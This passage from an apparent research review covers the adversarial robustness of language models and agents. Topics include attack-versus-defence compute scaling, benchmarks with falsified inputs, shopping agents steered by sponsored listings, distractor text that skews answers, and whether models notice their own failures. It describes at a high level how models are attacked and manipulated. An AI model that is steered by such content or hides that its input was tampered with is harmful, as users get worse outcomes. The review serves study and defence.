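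Making models larger without training them against attacks did not reliably make them more resistant. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model of one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a fifty-fold increase in size within the same family made attacks more successful. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

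Training against attacks helped models of every size, but attackers could keep up. For a model of fixed size, the computation needed to keep the same rate of success followed a curve of roughly this form:

attack computation = *c* × (defence computation)^*s*, with *s* below 1

If *s* were 0.5 (an illustrative value), a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. In larger models, however, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour. If that shift continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the best evidence against the claim that scale can never make attacks take too much compute, but it is an extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

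The trend also depends on the defender knowing roughly what to expect. After training against one kind of attack, larger models resisted a slightly different kind better than smaller ones did, but no model reliably resisted a very different kind. An adversary can look for an attack the defender hasn't trained against.

Recent work with agents suggests that more capable models are usually more robust, with large exceptions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on tasks in which information had been removed, added or falsified. On average, the models lost 22% of their score on one set of tasks and 26% on the other. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the rest, but the overall link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general capability index,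 yet on one set of tasks Pro lost 4% of its score and Flash lost 47%.

Robustness to one problem may not carry over to another. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that newer agents resisted misleading content better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it best but still fell into 58% of the traps that led agents in circles. Larger models can also be less robust than smaller ones. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), Qwen3-235B was less stable than a smaller Qwen3 model when researchers reworded problems, although the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Hermes models did not differ significantly.

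Shopping experiments show more clearly a failure that moves as models improve. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to buy the one product that best met a user's request. The online shops either presented products neutrally or used ordinary commercial techniques, such as sponsored listings, to steer agents toward other products. The table shows the results with steering.

| GPT-5.6 model and reasoning effort | Products per task | Runs in which it bought the best product |
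|---|---|---|
| Luna, low | about 70 | 0% |
| Terra, low | about 70 | 11.7% |
| Sol, low | about 70 | 51.7% |
| Sol, high | about 70 | 90.0% |
| Sol, high | 2,112 | 0% |

Sol found the best product in the larger catalogue in 90% of runs when the shop did not steer it, so the catalogue was not too hard in itself. When the shop steered it, Sol stopped at the first of 88 pages of results in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best. A stronger model and more reasoning had nearly removed this failure with 70 products, but it remained with 2,112. The large catalogue had only five tasks, so the size of the drop from 90% is more informative than the exact figure of zero.

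Li and colleagues then made the agent write down the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. Sol's success on the large catalogue rose from 0% to 80%. With the same procedure, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% on the smaller catalogues, so the procedure seems to depend on a capable model.

### Larger models that resist falsehoods but copy more noise

Making a model larger can also weaken one kind of error and strengthen another. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues measured how words placed before a question affect a model's answer in *Better and Worse with Scale* (April 2026). A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which softmax converts into a weight. The researchers compared each misleading word's logit with and without the added text. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the word's weight by about 7.

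| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Misleading word | Increase at 111 million parameters | Increase at 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

(The sentences are examples. The increases are averages over many factual questions.)

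As the models grew, the effect of a false statement fell to about a quarter of its original size, while the effect of a random word more than doubled. In the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in parameters roughly halved the first effect and raised the second by about 65%. Both trends also appeared in a second family of models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying patterns from the text and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. Because a random word makes no claim that the model could reject, nothing counteracts the copying.

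This is better evidence of a failure changing in kind than a new model's poor score on a new test, because they measured both effects across a range of sizes. But a higher logit for "calculator" doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, since it starts far behind "Berlin" and larger models also gave the correct answer a higher logit to begin with. Both model families also date from 2023, and their largest members have only 12 and 13 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have checked whether the trend continues in current models, whose later training may have changed it.

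### Whether a model notices that it is out of range

A blind spot does less damage if the model expresses doubt, checks its work or uses a tool. Models have some useful sense of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer a question far better than the question's difficulty did.

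On long tasks, a model's confidence does little to predict failure until late in the run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for a confidence score at every step of difficult research tasks. When a successful run and a failed run were paired at random, the successful one had the higher final score about 85% of the time. Halfway through the tasks, none of the signals they tested did better than 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence may refer to a plan they later drop. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to retry a finished run but a poor reason to intervene early. These percentages measure only how well the scores rank runs. A model that was 95% confident in its successes and 90% confident in its failures would rank them perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

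Long inputs can make a model's stated confidence a less reliable signal. Rodionov and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B nearly finished solutions to mathematics problems and asked how confident it was in them. It gave the highest rating to 62% of the solutions when only the problem came before them, and to 90% of the same solutions when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first.

Telling a model to recheck its work helped only partly. Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B recheck olympiad solutions it had written with irrelevant Shakespeare text in its context. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the text was kept and to 71.8% when it was removed. The smaller gain in the long context is a problem for any defence that relies on a model checking its own work on long inputs.

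Tools help only if a model detects that it needs them. In *MIRAGE* (2026), agents had to answer questions using evidence from earlier in a conversation. Some open models reported that they could answer but did not switch to a search tool when they could no longer use the evidence in their context. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools more often, and GPT-5 stayed correct on 76 of 100 questions through all three stages of the test. Frequent tool use does not prove that a model detected a failure, but it makes detection less necessary.

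Models can also invent an answer when a document doesn't contain one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open models on such questions. At 32,000 tokens, 17 of them invented answers more than a quarter of the time, and for most models the rate rose with length. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the text grew. But MiniMax M2 barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B improved.

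When the information itself is wrong, agents may give no sign of noticing. Xu and colleagues read the 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. They chose this model because its performance had dropped the most, and they read only failed runs, so they could have missed cases in which it noticed a problem and recovered.

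There is little direct evidence about the strongest models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major model releases since GPT-4 and found none that compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, describes experiments in which GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember. No published study appears to have tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can detect its own failures on long inputs.

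An outside check can make up for a model's poor estimates of its own reliability. Automated tests, for example, can expose a bug in a program however confident the model was in its code. An adversary then has to find an input that makes the model fail in a way the check misses, which is harder if the two make different mistakes.

### How far the Go results carry over

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because robustness ought to be easy to achieve there. The best programs are far stronger than humans, and each turn allows at most 362 choices, including a pass. Defending well against an attack is also good play, so a program need not become weaker in ordinary games to become more robust. A language model, by contrast, has to handle any text that a user types or a web page contains, and one that refuses more suspicious requests will probably refuse more innocent ones too. If blind spots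 survive repeated repairs in Go, language models probably have them as well.

Failures are also obvious in Go, because somebody loses the game. The shopping agents bought products that met every stated requirement, but a customer might never learn that a better one was on page 40, and developers can't repair a failure they don't know about.

Other differences favour language models. If the ring weakness comes from a lack of variety in self-play, language models are less likely to have a similar gap, because they learn from text by many people. They can also decline to answer, ask a question or run a program, whereas KataGo has to move.

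The Go adversaries also had unusually good conditions, since they could train against a frozen copy of KataGo and query its network freely. A company that runs a language model can limit how often people query it, look for signs of an attack, close accounts and update the model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a frozen copy to study for as long as they like.

The Go results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit, so high average scores cannot rule out such weaknesses in language models. Only tests on language models can show how common these weaknesses are and how much effort it would take to find them. The Go results also don't support the claim that such weaknesses persist at any scale, because none of the experiments varied the size of a network while holding everything else fixed.
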